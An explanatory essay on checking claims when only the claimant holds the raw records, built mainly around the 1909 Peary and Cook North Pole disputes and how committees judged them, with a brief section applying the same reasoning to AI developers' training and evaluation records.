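# Independent verification of claims when only the claimant holds the raw records

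## What does it mean to verify a claim when the claimant keeps the records?

Independent verification means that someone other than the claimant (the person or organisation making a claim) checks whether the claim is true. Usually the checker repeats the observation or looks for evidence held by others. For some claims neither will work, because the event is over and only the claimant holds the raw record, which is the first recording of what happened, before anyone copied, selected from or summarised it. Examples include an explorer's navigation log, a laboratory's data files, and the logs an artificial intelligence (AI) developer keeps of how it trained and tested a model. A reviewer of such a claim works mostly from what the claimant hands over, and has to decide how far to trust it.

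On 6 April 1909, the American naval officer Robert Peary recorded a latitude of 89°57′11″, within four miles of the North Pole. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a National Geographic Society panel reviewed his records and agreed unanimously that he had reached the Pole, although no one could confirm that his measurements were accurate. Matthew Henson, one of the five companions with him, had until then copied Peary's results into his own diary, but on 6 April Peary took his sights alone and kept the results to himself. *First to the North Pole* (Standish, 2009), the source for that last detail, is a list of facts hosted on a website that has taken a side in the polar dispute. If it is right, the only routine that gave someone else a copy of Peary's figures stopped on the day he claimed to have reached the Pole.

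### Authenticity, completeness and support

A reviewer of a notebook like Peary's can ask whether it is authentic, meaning that the claimant wrote it when and where he says he did and has not altered it since. Standish reports that the diary pages for 6 to 8 April were blank and that Peary had put loose slips of paper in their place. Binding roughly fixes the order of entries in a book, but a loose slip could have been written at the camp or at a desk months later. Standish also points out that the diary was nearly spotless, although polar travellers ate greasy pemmican with unwashed fingers and their diaries were usually black with it. The clean pages could mean that Peary copied the diary out later or that he kept it carefully, so they are weak evidence on their own.

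A reviewer also needs to check whether the claimant has left out anything that bears on the claim. On every earlier expedition, Peary had mapped how far the compass needle strayed from true north. He supplied no such figures for the polar journey and, according to Standish, gave no credible reason. Completeness is harder to check than authenticity because a reviewer can notice a gap only with a firm idea of what the records should contain. Peary's past practice provided that idea, but a reviewer has much less to go on when the claimant has no past practice and no numbered pages.

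Even if every slip is genuine and Peary held nothing back, the record still has to support the conclusion. One measurement of the sun's height above the horizon places an observer somewhere on a long line across the map. Fixing a position takes a second measurement, hours later, which gives another line that crosses the first. A reviewer could accept each figure as honest and still conclude that the figures don't establish where the traveller was.

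A record can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. A laboratory that hands over genuine files from its successful experiments but withholds the failures has provided an authentic but incomplete record. A skilled forger will produce a record that supports the conclusion but isn't authentic. "We reviewed the records" therefore means little unless the reviewer says which check they made and how.

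### Why a consistent log is weak evidence

Reviewers can always check records for internal consistency from a desk, without anyone's help. They can see whether the dates run in order, the distances add up, and the sums are correct. Consistency is stronger evidence when it would have been harder to invent, and this was not hard to do with sextant readings.

A sextant measures the angle between the sun and the horizon. For an observer at latitude L, that angle H follows from the formula

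sin H = sin L · sin d + cos L · cos d · cos t

where d is the sun's declination (how far north of the equator it stands, which an almanac lists for every hour) and t is an angle that depends on the time and the observer's longitude. An honest navigator measures H and works towards an unknown position. A forger picks the position first and calculates H. At the Pole itself L is 90 degrees, the second term vanishes, and H equals d. The forger can copy the number out of the almanac, undo the usual corrections for the bending of light and for the instrument, and write the result down as a reading. To land three nautical miles short of the Pole, he shifts the angle by up to three sixtieths of a degree.

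Honest navigators do the same arithmetic every day. *Sight Reductions*, a chapter of the United States government's navigation manual, teaches them to choose an assumed position, compute the height that the sun or star would have there, and compare it with the height they measured. A forger does the first two steps but leaves out the comparison. Standish considers it easier to fabricate a sight from a known time and place than to work out a place from a real sight.

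Peary took the opposite view. He told a Congressional committee in 1911 that his observations would not stand a test unless they were genuine, according to a cable in a New Zealand newspaper, the Dominion (*Peary's Polar Exploits*, 1911). But in December 1909 a retired navigator, Captain Loose, had sworn that he manufactured observations in a New York hotel for Frederick Cook, an American physician who claimed to have reached the Pole a year before Peary. In *Cook Cross-Examined*, which the Taranaki Daily News printed in 1910, Loose describes sitting up at night to produce sixteen sights at the Pole, eight of them giving exactly 90 degrees, in a form that Danish scientists "could not shoot holes through". Cook's secretary denied it. According to the Dominion's *Cook's Records* (1909), he said that Cook had only let Loose read his records, had used none of Loose's figures, and had discharged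 him for drunkenness. Whether or not Loose told the truth about Cook, anyone with an almanac and patience could use the method he describes.

A better argument for Peary's claim than the one he made himself is that his readings contain realistic errors. Real sights scatter because hands shake and horizons blur, while a careless forger produces numbers that are too consistent. The Navigation Foundation, which examined Peary's case decades later, found his readings, small errors included, too realistic to be fakes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Foundation Backs Peary's Polar Exploration Claim*. This helps rule out an ignorant forger, but it does little to rule out an experienced navigator, who knows what real scatter looks like and can add it.

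A long record is also harder to fake than a short one. Donald Crowhurst, an English amateur sailor in the round-the-world race of 1968–69, stayed in the Atlantic while reporting that he was circling the globe. He worked out false plots in a set of spare logbooks, according to *Book reveals fascinating angle to Golden Globe race* in Yachting Monthly. He spent many hours on them, and the false entries were often more work than true ones would have been. A few polar sights can be invented in an evening, but months of positions take much longer because they must also fit the weather and the sailor's own radio messages. Crowhurst had reason to fear that experienced sailors would examine his logs if he won.

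Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the amount by which a reviewer's belief in the claim should change. It multiplies the initial odds that the claim is true by the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claimant forged the record. All the probabilities in the table below are invented for illustration, and the reviewer starts at even odds (50%). The external trace is any evidence of the event that the claimant does not control.

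| What the reviewer finds | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the record is forged | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is consistent | 0.95 | 0.80 | about 54% |
| The log contradicts itself | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| An external trace turns up | 0.90 | 0.05 | about 95% |
| An expected trace is missing | 0.10 | 0.95 | about 10% |

In the first row the ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so even odds become 1.19 to 1, and the reviewer's confidence rises from 50% to 54%. The trace has a ratio of 18, so even odds become 18 to 1, or about 95%. On these numbers, a contradiction in the log changes the reviewer's confidence much more than agreement does, so consistency checks are worth making even though passing them proves little.

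More pages do not make the evidence in the first row strong. A reviewer who found ten consistent notebooks and multiplied the odds by 1.19 for each would get 85%. That would be a mistake, because it treats the notebooks as independent evidence, when one forger could have written all ten from the same plan.

A traveller has no way to mark the North Pole, because it lies on drifting sea ice, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Discovered the North Pole* explains. A missing flag is therefore not evidence against a claim, since it would be missing either way; the last row of the table applies only where a true claim would probably have left a trace. Michael Robinson's blog Time to Eat the Dogs (2008) names ocean soundings, which measure depth with a weighted line, as the best evidence Cook or Peary could have brought home. Nobody had yet measured the depth at the Pole, so a forger could not calculate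 it as he could a sextant reading, and anyone who got there later could compare. Cook had left the equipment behind as too heavy. Peary's line ran out before it touched bottom, which gave him only a minimum depth that much of the Arctic basin would match.

Cook's defenders have looked for something similar inside his narrative. Euller, in *The Centenary of the Birth of Frederick A. Cook*, concedes that it is unremarkable for a single author with ample time to produce a consistent account. He bases his case on things Cook reported that other people confirmed only later, such as a westward drift of the ice and flat-topped ice islands. This is much better evidence than neat arithmetic, because it is hard to invent a fact that nobody knows. But it bears only on whether Cook travelled far out over the ice, since a man who did that and turned back short of the Pole could have seen the same things.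 Euller also grants that neither Cook's claim nor Peary's will ever have positive proof.

The South Pole lies on land, and the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who knew of the quarrel in the north, planned his evidence for reaching it in advance. In December 1911 his men set out flags for miles around their estimated position. Two men stood watch for each observation and signed each other's navigation books, so a forgery would have needed accomplices. Amundsen also left a tent with letters in it, which the British explorer Robert Falcon Scott found a month later after navigating to the Pole independently. In the diary entries that Anthony Fogg quotes, Scott describes finding a black flag, dog tracks and, in the tent, a record with the names of five Norwegians. Scott confirmed Amundsen's claim even though he had badly wanted to be first and had every reason to wish it false.

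### Who has to prove what

Evidence often fails to settle a question, and the burden of proof then determines which side loses. For a claim of discovery, the burden normally falls on the claimant. This is partly custom, but when the claimant keeps the records it is also practical, because nobody else could have improved the evidence. Cook, for example, could have carried a sounding line, and Peary could have gone on sharing his sights with Henson.

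A burden of proof comes with a standard, the level of belief at which the reviewer will call a claim proven. If the standard is 95%, again an invented figure, a reviewer who ends at 54% has to answer "not proven". "Disproved" would take evidence that pushed belief close to zero, so a wide range of belief falls between the two. A Danish commission examined Cook's papers in December 1909 and, according to Ohio State University Libraries, found them insufficient to prove that he had reached the Pole. Cook insisted in *My attainment of the Pole* that this was not a finding that he had failed to reach it. He was logically right, but this did not help him much, because a claimant who carries the burden of proof gets no credit for a claim that merely has not been disproved.

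Some evidence can disprove a claim but not prove it. Standish gives the example of a photograph that shows the sun's height. On 6 April 1909 the sun was between 6 and 7 degrees above the horizon at the Pole, but it also passed through that band twice the same day across most of the earth. A photograph with the sun at 10 degrees would have disproved Peary's account, while one with the sun between 6 and 7 degrees would fit his account and countless others. Reviewers who work from a claimant's own records often find that their tests are of this kind, and a report that the claim "passed" then means only that one way of disproving it did not succeed.

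The burden of proof also falls on whoever makes the claim, whether they say that Cook reached the Pole or that he bought forged observations. A reviewer can answer "not proven" to both without contradiction.

### What withheld records allow a reviewer to infer

Claimants often hand over only some of their records, or none, and the reviewer has to decide whether the refusal counts as evidence.

An English court faced this problem in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The goldsmith offered three halfpence, the boy refused and asked for his jewel back, and the apprentice returned the empty socket. At the trial, members of the trade told the jury what the best jewel that would fit the socket was worth. The jury followed the Chief Justice's direction,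 reprinted in the Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, to "presume the strongest against" the goldsmith and award the value of the best jewel unless he produced the original and showed it to be of lower quality.

When a court draws an adverse inference, it fills the gap left by missing evidence with the assumption least favourable to the party withholding it. The court in *Armory v Delamirie* drew on the maxim that all things are presumed against a destroyer of evidence. Regan (2015) reports in *Strange but true* that judges have since extended the principle to fields including phone hacking and professional negligence.

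The inference was narrower than the maxim suggests. The boy had already shown that there had been a jewel and that the shop had taken the stones, so the jury presumed only their quality. The socket limited how large a stone they could presume, and the goldsmith could have ended the matter at any time by producing the stones. A reviewer who wants to reason in the same way about missing files needs outside evidence that the files exist and of roughly what they could contain.

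Economists reached a similar result by a different argument. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, asked what buyers should infer about a seller who could prove the quality of his goods but stays silent. Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If all ten stay silent, buyers pay the average, 5.5. The sellers with goods of 6 and above would get more by showing proof, so they do. The average among the silent sellers drops to 3, and the sellers at 4 and 5 now show proof too. The average falls to 2, so the seller at 3 shows proof, then the seller at 2, leaving only the seller with the worst goods silent. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers who follow this reasoning assume that any silent seller has the worst goods.

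The argument holds only if the seller has the information, the buyers know he has it, and showing it costs him nothing. He must also be able to withhold it but unable to lie about it, and a reviewer of private records cannot assume that lying is impossible. If logs are easy to forge, the seller with the worst goods can produce "proof" too, so disclosure is less convincing and silence is less damning.

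Legitimate secrecy also does harm, because it lets sellers with poor goods stay silent without giving themselves away. Suppose now that there are twenty sellers, two at each quality level from 1 to 10, and that one of each pair is bound by confidentiality and may show nothing. Buyers cannot tell which. The ten bound sellers stay silent, and their average quality is 5.5. Among the ten who are free to disclose, those at 5 and above still benefit from doing so, while those at 1 to 4 stay silent and pass for sellers who are bound. Fourteen sellers are now silent, with an average quality of about 4.6. Silence therefore suggests goods that are slightly below average but far from the worst, and the four sellers who chose it are paid more than their goods are worth.

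The same excuse weakens the legal inference. Unlike the goldsmith, who had no innocent reason to keep the stones, a hospital has one for refusing to publish patient files, and a jury that presumed the worst of it would often be wrong. The reviewer can test whether the reason explains the whole refusal. Peary kept his proofs from Congress for over a year, saying that an agreement with his publishers forbade their release, and, according to Standish, he was still giving this reason after his book had come out. Continuing to refuse after the reason has expired supports the inference again. So does refusing to show the records even to one inspector bound to silence, or to let that inspector pick a sample, since a fear of publication explains neither.

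### The records of an AI developer

AI developers have many such reasons to withhold their records, which include model weights, checkpoints and evaluation transcripts. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. In a training run, a computer feeds the program data and adjusts the weights a little at a time, often over weeks or months. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of the run. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, so a company that treats the model as its main asset guards them closely. An evaluation transcript is the full log of what someone asked a model during a test and what the model did, as distinct from the score that the developer publishes.

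A transcript is a text file, and fabricating one is no harder than copying a declination from an almanac. In one respect, though, the AI reviewer may be better placed than the panel that examined Peary's slips. Nobody can repeat Peary's observations on the ice of April 1909, but a developer that has kept the checkpoint can let an outsider put the same questions to it again. The outsider would still need some assurance that this checkpoint produced the published score.

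## How did committees judge the rival North Pole claims of 1909?

In October 1909 the National Geographic Society in Washington asked Cook and Peary to submit their proofs to a committee of scientists. Peary agreed. Cook refused because he had promised to show his to the University of Copenhagen first, according to Kellscraft Studio's *Verdict of the Scientific Tribunals*, which reprints a chapter from a book of the time. Each man therefore went before a body that had already backed him in some way. The Society had put $1,000 into Peary's expedition, according to a Smithsonian Magazine article sympathetic to Cook, and the university had given Cook an honorary degree.

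### Cook's typed copies

The university appointed six specialists, chaired by Elis Strömgren, its professor of astronomy. The other members were two astronomers from the observatories at Copenhagen and Lund, the director of the meteorological institute, the director of navigation and the chief pilot. They later brought in Knud Rasmussen, a Danish explorer. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute by Edward Stafford, Peary's grandson, Rasmussen had supported Cook until he saw the papers.

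Cook's secretary, Walter Lonsdale, gave the commission two typed documents. One was a 61-page account of the journey, which the commission found to be essentially the story Cook had already published in the New York Herald. The other was a 16-page copy from Cook's notebooks, covering 18 March to 13 June 1908. Lonsdale repeatedly assured the commission that this copy was complete, by which he meant that it included everything Cook thought useful for the examination.

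The copy gave results but none of the original astronomical observations, so the commission could not check Cook's calculations or judge whether his readings looked real. Captain Loose had sworn that he invented sixteen sights for Cook. If he did, Cook did not send those sights to Copenhagen, though he could have sent positions calculated from them. The commission did not mention Loose in its report.

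Lonsdale said that Cook's notebooks were travelling to Europe by another route, for safety, and were due within days. They did not arrive, and Lonsdale could not say where Cook was. By the time the commission questioned Lonsdale on 17 December, its members had each read the papers and found them worthless for deciding the matter. Lonsdale brought a letter from Cook in an envelope postmarked Marseilles. Cook wrote that he had left his instruments and most of his astronomical observations at Etah, in northern Greenland, and that without them a final judgment "seems unwise and impossible".

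In the report that the University of Copenhagen published on 21 December 1909, the commission concluded that Cook's material contained "no proof whatsoever" that he had reached the Pole. The commission said it could not be certain that he had made the observations he referred to, and that he had left out practical details, such as those of his sledge journeys, that might have served as a check.

The original diaries reached Copenhagen in January 1910. The university's council examined them and found no sign that Loose had altered them, according to the Dominion. The council also found no proof that Cook had reached the Pole and no decisive proof that he had not, and it let him keep his honorary degree for the time being. The originals at least partly resolved the question of authenticity, but the verdict did not change because most of the observations were still in Greenland.

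Before sledging south in April 1909, Cook left three boxes of instruments and records with Harry Whitney, an American sportsman who promised to bring them to New York. Whitney went home on Peary's ship. He later told the New York Herald that Peary had refused to allow anything of Cook's on board, so he had hidden the boxes among rocks near the shore. Smithsonian Magazine reports that nobody has recovered them. The Herald had published Cook's polar story, so it had reason to print Whitney's account. If Whitney's account is true, it weakens the inference that Cook was holding back records because they would have hurt him. It doesn't explain why Cook kept his diary but left behind the only figures that could support his claim.

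Other people checked details in Cook's newspaper articles. American Heritage's *Peary Or Cook*, by John Edward Weems, who leans towards Peary, describes two of these checks. In the Herald, Cook drew attention to the sun swinging above the ice at midnight on 7 April 1908, and gave his position the day before as 86°36′ north. John Stockwell, a professor of astronomy, calculated that the midnight sun would have been visible at that latitude from 1 April. The sun is lowest at midnight, when it is L + d − 90 degrees above the horizon, where L is the latitude and d the sun's declination. On 7 April d was about 7 degrees, so at Cook's stated position the midnight sun would have been about three and a half degrees up, or seven times its own width. Stockwell calculated that a man who saw it for the first time that night would have been near 82°5′, more than 250 nautical miles further south.

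Cook replied that haze had hidden the horizon on the earlier nights, which could be true, and he added the haze to the sentence in his book. George Kennan, a journalist who had travelled in Siberia, raised a harder problem about food. Cook said that he left land with 805 pounds of pemmican and 218 pounds of other food, and that each man and dog ate a pound of pemmican a day. He had two companions for most of the way and 26 dogs at the start. At a pound a day each, all 1,023 pounds would last the three men and 26 dogs 35 days. Kennan allowed for the dogs that Cook lost on the way and got 42 days, for a journey of at least 84 days. Cook never answered him, but he changed the food figures in the book too. Readers could catch both changes because the Herald had already printed his first version, which he could not alter.

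### The photograph from Mount McKinley

By then Cook was also in trouble over his 1906 claim to have made the first ascent of Mount McKinley in Alaska, the highest mountain in North America. He had published a photograph of his companion, Edward Barrill, standing on what he said was the summit. In October 1909 Barrill swore that they had never reached the top. The Peary Arctic Club, a group of wealthy men who paid for Peary's expeditions, released his affidavit, and the club's president, Thomas Hubbard, owned the newspaper that printed it. The Herald then reported that Barrill had met Peary's representatives to talk about money before swearing the affidavit, and quoted his business partner as saying that Barrill expected to make between $5,000 and $10,000. Barrill had told the opposite story for years and may have taken money to change it, so his testimony was weak evidence for either side.

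Others could test Cook's photograph without him. In 1910 Herschel Parker and Belmore Browne, two climbers who had been with Cook earlier in the 1906 expedition, returned to Alaska with his pictures to search for the spot. They matched the rocks to a small outcrop about twenty miles from the summit and photographed it themselves. Stafford notes that the first party to climb the mountain later found the top completely unlike Cook's pictures and description. The American Alpine Club, of which Cook and Peary were founding members, expelled Cook in 1910, according to Moore's *Charge of Hoax Against Robert E. Peary Examined* (1983).

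Parker and Browne could do this because the rocks were still there. Peary also brought home photographs of his last camp, but the ice in them had drifted away, so nobody could return to the same scene. Moore, who defends Peary, argues that nobody in 1909 could have proved that he had reached a point in the Arctic Ocean out of sight of land that a photograph could identify, unless a separate party confirmed it. Moore offers this as an excuse for Peary's thin evidence, and it is a fair one, but it also makes the certainty of Peary's judges surprising.

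The McKinley photograph is only indirect evidence about the Pole, since it is no evidence of where Cook was in April 1908. But his polar claim rested almost entirely on his word, and Parker and Browne had shown that his claim to have reached McKinley's summit was false.

### Peary's papers and the baggage room

According to *Peary Submits Proofs*, an American newspaper report, the National Geographic Society referred Peary's records to three men and announced that it had to decide only whether he had reached the Pole. The three were highly qualified. Henry Gannett was chief geographer of the United States Geological Survey, Rear Admiral Colby Chester had run the Naval Observatory, and O. H. Tittmann was superintendent of the Coast and Geodetic Survey, the government's coastal mapping service.

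The three judges were also close to Peary. His book (on Project Gutenberg) lists Gannett and Tittmann as founders of the Society, and Gannett as its vice-president. Smithsonian Magazine adds that one of the three was Peary's friend, that the navy had officially assigned Peary to Tittmann's survey for the expedition, and that the New York Times had quoted another of them as a sceptic about Cook.

Peary had sent the Society some of his records in October. *Peary Presents Further Proof of Discovery*, another newspaper report, describes how he came to Washington on 1 November with more records, which he had refused to let out of his custody, and how the subcommittee began its examination that day. The three men spent the afternoon with Peary, looking at some of the records. In the evening they went to the railway station, where his instruments were in a trunk in a poorly lit baggage room. Smithsonian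 Magazine reports that, by Peary's own account, they looked at the instruments but did not examine them carefully.

A sextant can be out of adjustment. An error of one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, in the sun's height moves a calculated latitude by one nautical mile, and Peary claimed to have been about three miles from the Pole. To find such an error, the subcommittee would have had to measure known angles with the sextant in good light, which it could not do in the baggage room where it opened his trunk. Yet in its report, which Peary reprinted in his book, the subcommittee listed his journal, his observations and "all his instruments" and said that its members had examined them carefully.

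The Society's board accepted the report on 3 November 1909, or on the 4th according to Peary's book. In two sentences, the subcommittee lists what Peary submitted and declares itself "unanimously of the opinion" that he reached the Pole on 6 April. The rest of the report is praise for how he managed the expedition. The report contains no calculation, estimate of error, or mention of any difficulty that the three men had considered and dismissed.

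The board voted Peary a gold medal and decided to investigate whether anyone had reached the Pole before him. For that inquiry it wanted a new subcommittee that could send for papers and, if necessary, travel to inspect original records, a much more demanding plan than the one it had just used. Even Stafford, Peary's grandson, who considers the claim fully proven, concedes that the three men did Peary "an unwitting disservice" by not making a more thorough analysis. He attributes this to their already knowing Peary's work and integrity. If so, they relied partly on their good opinion of Peary when they should have relied on his records.

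### Congress asks for proof

Some members of Congress wanted to make Peary a rear admiral, but their colleagues were harder to satisfy than the Society. In February 1910 a six-member House subcommittee voted unanimously against the promotion, according to *Proposed Peary Pension*, a New Zealand newspaper report. In March it refused him any honour until he submitted proof. Peary would not submit it because, according to the Utah newspaper report *Peary Down*, doing so would interfere with his lectures and magazine articles.

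Members of the subcommittee were already comparing Peary's speeds, which they could do without his notebook. Peary had averaged nine miles a day over the month it took him to travel about 280 nautical miles from the coast to the camp where Robert Bartlett, the captain of his ship, turned back on 1 April. By his account, he then covered the remaining 133 miles to the Pole at about 26 miles a day and returned to the camp in about three days, or 44 miles a day. The Dominion reported the three speeds side by side. The sudden increase came just as Bartlett, the last man other than Peary who had been fixing the party's position, left for home.

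The average of nine miles a day is unfair to Peary because it includes the days he spent waiting for open water to close. Without them he averaged 12.8 miles, according to American Heritage. The article also gives reasons why he might have sped up after Bartlett left: he had kept the best dogs and men for the end, the ice improves away from land, and on the way back he had a broken trail with snow houses already built. Moore compares him with the winner of the 1981 sled race from Anchorage to Nome, who averaged almost 85 miles a day for over twelve days. But that race follows an established trail, mostly over land, and Peary was crossing drifting sea ice that his men sometimes had to cut through with axes. Stafford makes a closer comparison, noting that Peary and Bartlett took the same number of marches from Bartlett's camp back to land. But nobody disputes Peary's speed on that stretch,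 and there is nobody to compare him with on the part of the journey where his speeds are disputed.

Until Bartlett left, Peary had taken some care over witnesses. He had Ross Marvin, an engineering professor, and later Bartlett take observations and sign certificates of the expedition's position, and he printed facsimiles of the certificates in his book. His companions for the last 133 miles were Matthew Henson and four Inuit, Ootah, Ooqueah, Seegloo and Egingwah. Peary's defenders disagree about whether Henson could have served as a check. Stafford writes that Henson had almost no knowledge of navigation, and that Peary took him instead of Bartlett because Henson was the better sledge driver and Bartlett was a British subject. Moore, who knew Henson for nearly twenty years, says that Marvin had taught Henson to find latitude and that Henson could quite capably have checked the readings,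 but Peary never asked him to.

Peary finally brought his diary to the committee in January 1911. According to the Dominion, he testified that he had covered 25 miles a day on the final dash and 30 on the last day. Several congressmen were surprised at how clean the diary was, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes Representative Henry Helgesen of North Dakota asking why it had no pemmican stains. In 1916, Helgesen put a long critique of Peary's testimony into the congressional record (*Explorers and Expeditions, Arctic*).

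The committee also heard from Tittmann about the claim, according to the catalogue entry for the House Committee on Naval Affairs' *Statement of Mr. O. H. Tittmann* (1911). He was one of the three men who had accepted it for the Society.

Peary's strongest technical support came from Hugh Mitchell, a mathematician at Tittmann's survey. The New Zealand Times' *Peary and the Pole* (1911) reports that an expert surveyor who had examined the documents testified that Peary passed within a mile of the Pole. The newspaper doesn't name the surveyor, but he was almost certainly Mitchell. Mitchell and a colleague, Charles Duvall, had worked through Peary's figures separately, using different methods. In a joint report, they concluded that Peary probably came within 1.6 geographic (roughly nautical) miles of the Pole, and possibly within a stone's throw.

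Mitchell and Duvall reached the same answer by different methods, so their arithmetic was probably correct. But both started from the readings in Peary's notebook. If Peary had invented those readings to fit a position near the Pole, both methods would still have given that position. Mitchell could testify to the position calculated from the readings, but he had no way of knowing whether Peary took them there. According to Stafford, he and Duvall had also done the work at Peary's request. They published it in Hubbard, Peary and colleagues' *To students of Arctic exploration* (1913), with Peary and the president of the club that had paid for his expedition as co-authors.

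The subcommittee's chairman, Thomas Butler of Pennsylvania, told Peary that he accepted his word, "but your proofs I know nothing at all about". The subcommittee approved the bill by four votes to three, and the minority recorded "deep-rooted doubts", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Stafford says that the majority and the minority both concluded that Peary had reached the Pole. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the minority accepted the claim while still doubting it.

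The full committee then backed the bill unanimously, according to *Letter from Robert E. Peary to Theodore Roosevelt* (1911), in which Peary also asked Roosevelt to lobby his friends in Congress. The committee praised Peary for "a most remarkable and wonderful service", in a passage quoted in the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Discoverer of the North Pole*. The House passed the bill by 154 votes to 34, and Congress made Peary a rear admiral on the retired list, with a pension. The act avoids the word "discovery" but thanks him for Arctic exploration "resulting in" his reaching the Pole, so Congress endorsed his claim as part of thanking him for his wider exploration.

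### Two standards of proof

| | Copenhagen on Cook | The Society on Peary | The House on Peary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Astronomers, navigators and an explorer | Two surveyors and an admiral, two of them founders of Peary's sponsor | Elected politicians |
| Original records | None in December; diaries in January | Journal, observations and instruments, for about a day | Diary, at the hearing |
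| People questioned | Cook's secretary | Peary | Peary, Tittmann and a calculator |
| What counted as enough | Proof in the documents | Not stated | For the chairman, Peary's word |
| Published reasons | A list of the papers and their defects | A bare conclusion | Hearings and a committee report |

Both bodies that ruled in 1909 had a reason to favour the explorer whose claim they were judging. The University of Copenhagen had honoured Cook and ruled against him even though this somewhat embarrassed the university, so its verdict is hard to attribute to bias. The National Geographic Society ruled for Peary, whom it had sponsored. Its finding could still have been right, but the sponsorship meant it needed better support than two sentences.

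Peary's records were stronger than Cook's. He submitted sextant readings, which Cook did not, and for most of the route other men's signatures appeared beside his own. A fair panel could have rated his evidence well above Cook's and still found neither claim proven. The Copenhagen committee had asked whether it could be certain that the claimant had made his observations as he said. The Society doesn't seem to have asked this about Peary. Even with his notebook available, the answer for the last 133 miles would have been no, because he had taken every reading on that stretch himself.

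The people who had travelled with Cook and Peary were the obvious witnesses, but they play no part in either body's report. Peary's assistants questioned Cook's two companions, Etukishook and Ahwelah, on board Peary's ship, and Peary published a transcript in which they said they had gone only a few days north over the ice. Whitney, who spoke their language, later said they had told him that the questions confused them and that they did not understand the papers they were told to mark. Rasmussen interviewed the four Inuit who had gone with Peary, and according to Stafford they confirmed Peary's account in every detail. None of these men used latitude, so they could not have said whether they had stood at the Pole, but they could have said how many days they marched and whether they lost sight of land. Those answers, given to an interviewer who worked for neither rival, would have been enough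 to expose a journey that stopped near the coast.

Anyone who reads Copenhagen's published reasons can still see what the commission had, what it asked for and didn't get, and why it ruled as it did, and can disagree with it on a particular point. Readers can't do that with the Society's report. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Peary never showed his diary again after the hearing, so nobody could repeat the examination until his family opened his records for a review published in 1988. Yet the Society's 1909 verdict fitted the story most people came to believe. The historian Lyle Dick finds that the weight of writing since 1909 has favoured Peary (Dick 2004).

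## Did opening explorers' records later settle the disputes?

After the 1911 hearing, Peary's diary stayed with his family. For 75 years Peary, his widow Josephine and their daughter Marie refused all requests to see his papers. His grandson Edward Stafford said in Yankee's *Did Peary Reach the North Pole on April 6, 1909?* (1989) that Peary had feared his enemies would find something in the papers to use against him.

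The family made an exception for Isaiah Bowman, head of the American Geographical Society and a friend of Marie's, who examined the records at her home in July 1935. DIO's *Errors*, a heated page by one of Peary's main critics, quotes from Bowman's letters. In May 1935 he told a sceptical author, Henshaw Ward, that no evidence from the Pole was available. When Ward died that autumn, Bowman warned his executor against publishing Ward's book, arguing that Ward had never had access to the original records. Yale University Press dropped the book. If the letters are quoted fairly, the closed archive protected Peary's claim, because critics could not test it and his defenders could dismiss them for not having done so.

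In 1983 an American television film portrayed Cook as a hero and Peary as a brute. Stafford was furious. He read the diaries, thought them plainly authentic, and persuaded the family to end the argument by opening the papers in 1984.

### Herbert reads the diary

According to Keeney and Keeney's *From Louisville to the North Pole*, the National Geographic Society accepted Peary's claim in 1909 after a day's examination and later commissioned the British explorer Wally Herbert to study Peary's logs. Herbert had reached the Pole by dog sledge on 6 April 1969. If Peary had failed, Herbert would be the first person to have done so, as the Los Angeles Times' *A Glorious Feat?* points out. A verdict against Peary could therefore benefit Herbert but harm the Society that chose him.

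Herbert found that Peary had written "The Pole at last!!!" on a loose page and slipped it into the diary at 6 April. Peary had left the destination blank on the diary's opening page, which described a journey from his ship "to ——— and return". Sports Illustrated's *New Light on an Old Issue* (1989) quotes Herbert asking why a man who filled in the date of his return left out the two words he had lived for. Herbert also thought that drifting ice could have carried Peary 30 to 60 miles off course, and that his "astonishingly slack" navigational records made it impossible to tell. He concluded in the Society's magazine in September 1988 that Peary had failed to provide conclusive evidence and that the truth might never be known.

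Peary may have left the blank on the diary's opening page because he knew he had fallen short, or because he was honest and wasn't sure he had come close enough. Stafford admitted that Herbert had him "about half convinced" of the second explanation. Either way, the diary held no observation that placed Peary somewhere else. Peary's son Robert told Yankee that the observations "could be faked" and that one had to judge them by the man who wrote them. The chairman of the House subcommittee had said much the same in 1911, when he took Peary's word without understanding his proofs.

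### The sheet of figures

A few weeks after Herbert's article, Dennis Rawlins, a Baltimore astronomer and the critic behind DIO, announced that he had found what looked like an admission by Peary. Rawlins had argued since 1973 that Peary probably never reached the Pole. The document, covered in figures, was among Bowman's papers at Johns Hopkins University. Peary's family had kept it in an envelope marked "Original Observations made by R. E. Peary U.S.N. at 90°N. Lat.", with the dates 5 and 6 April 1909.

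Rawlins took some of the numbers for sextant angles and others for compass bearings. He calculated from them that Peary had got no further than 88°15′, about 105 nautical miles short of the Pole. If he was right, Peary knew his position that day and concealed it.

At the Society's request, the Navigation Foundation, a small nonprofit run by the retired admiral Thomas Davies, studied the sheet. In February 1989 it reported that Rawlins had misread the figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Polar Experts Ease Doubts Over Tainted Peary Claims*. The numbers were part of a check on Peary's chronometers, the precise clocks that navigators carry, and not bearings. The sheet also named the star Betelgeuse, which Peary could not have seen in April 1909 because the sun never set on his route. The investigators also found a letter in which Marie wrote that her mother had admitted she might have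 misdated the envelope. They concluded that the figures came from Peary's 1906 expedition and revealed "absolutely nothing about whether Peary reached the pole".

Rawlins conceded several mistakes and called the Foundation's work competent. According to DIO, he retracted the claim in full within two weeks. DIO adds that an astronomer whom Bowman consulted privately in 1936 had also mistaken the numbers for compass bearings, so hostility to Peary can't fully explain the error. The sheet was genuine, but Rawlins had relied on the family's label for when and where Peary wrote it.

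### Shadows, soundings and the torn page

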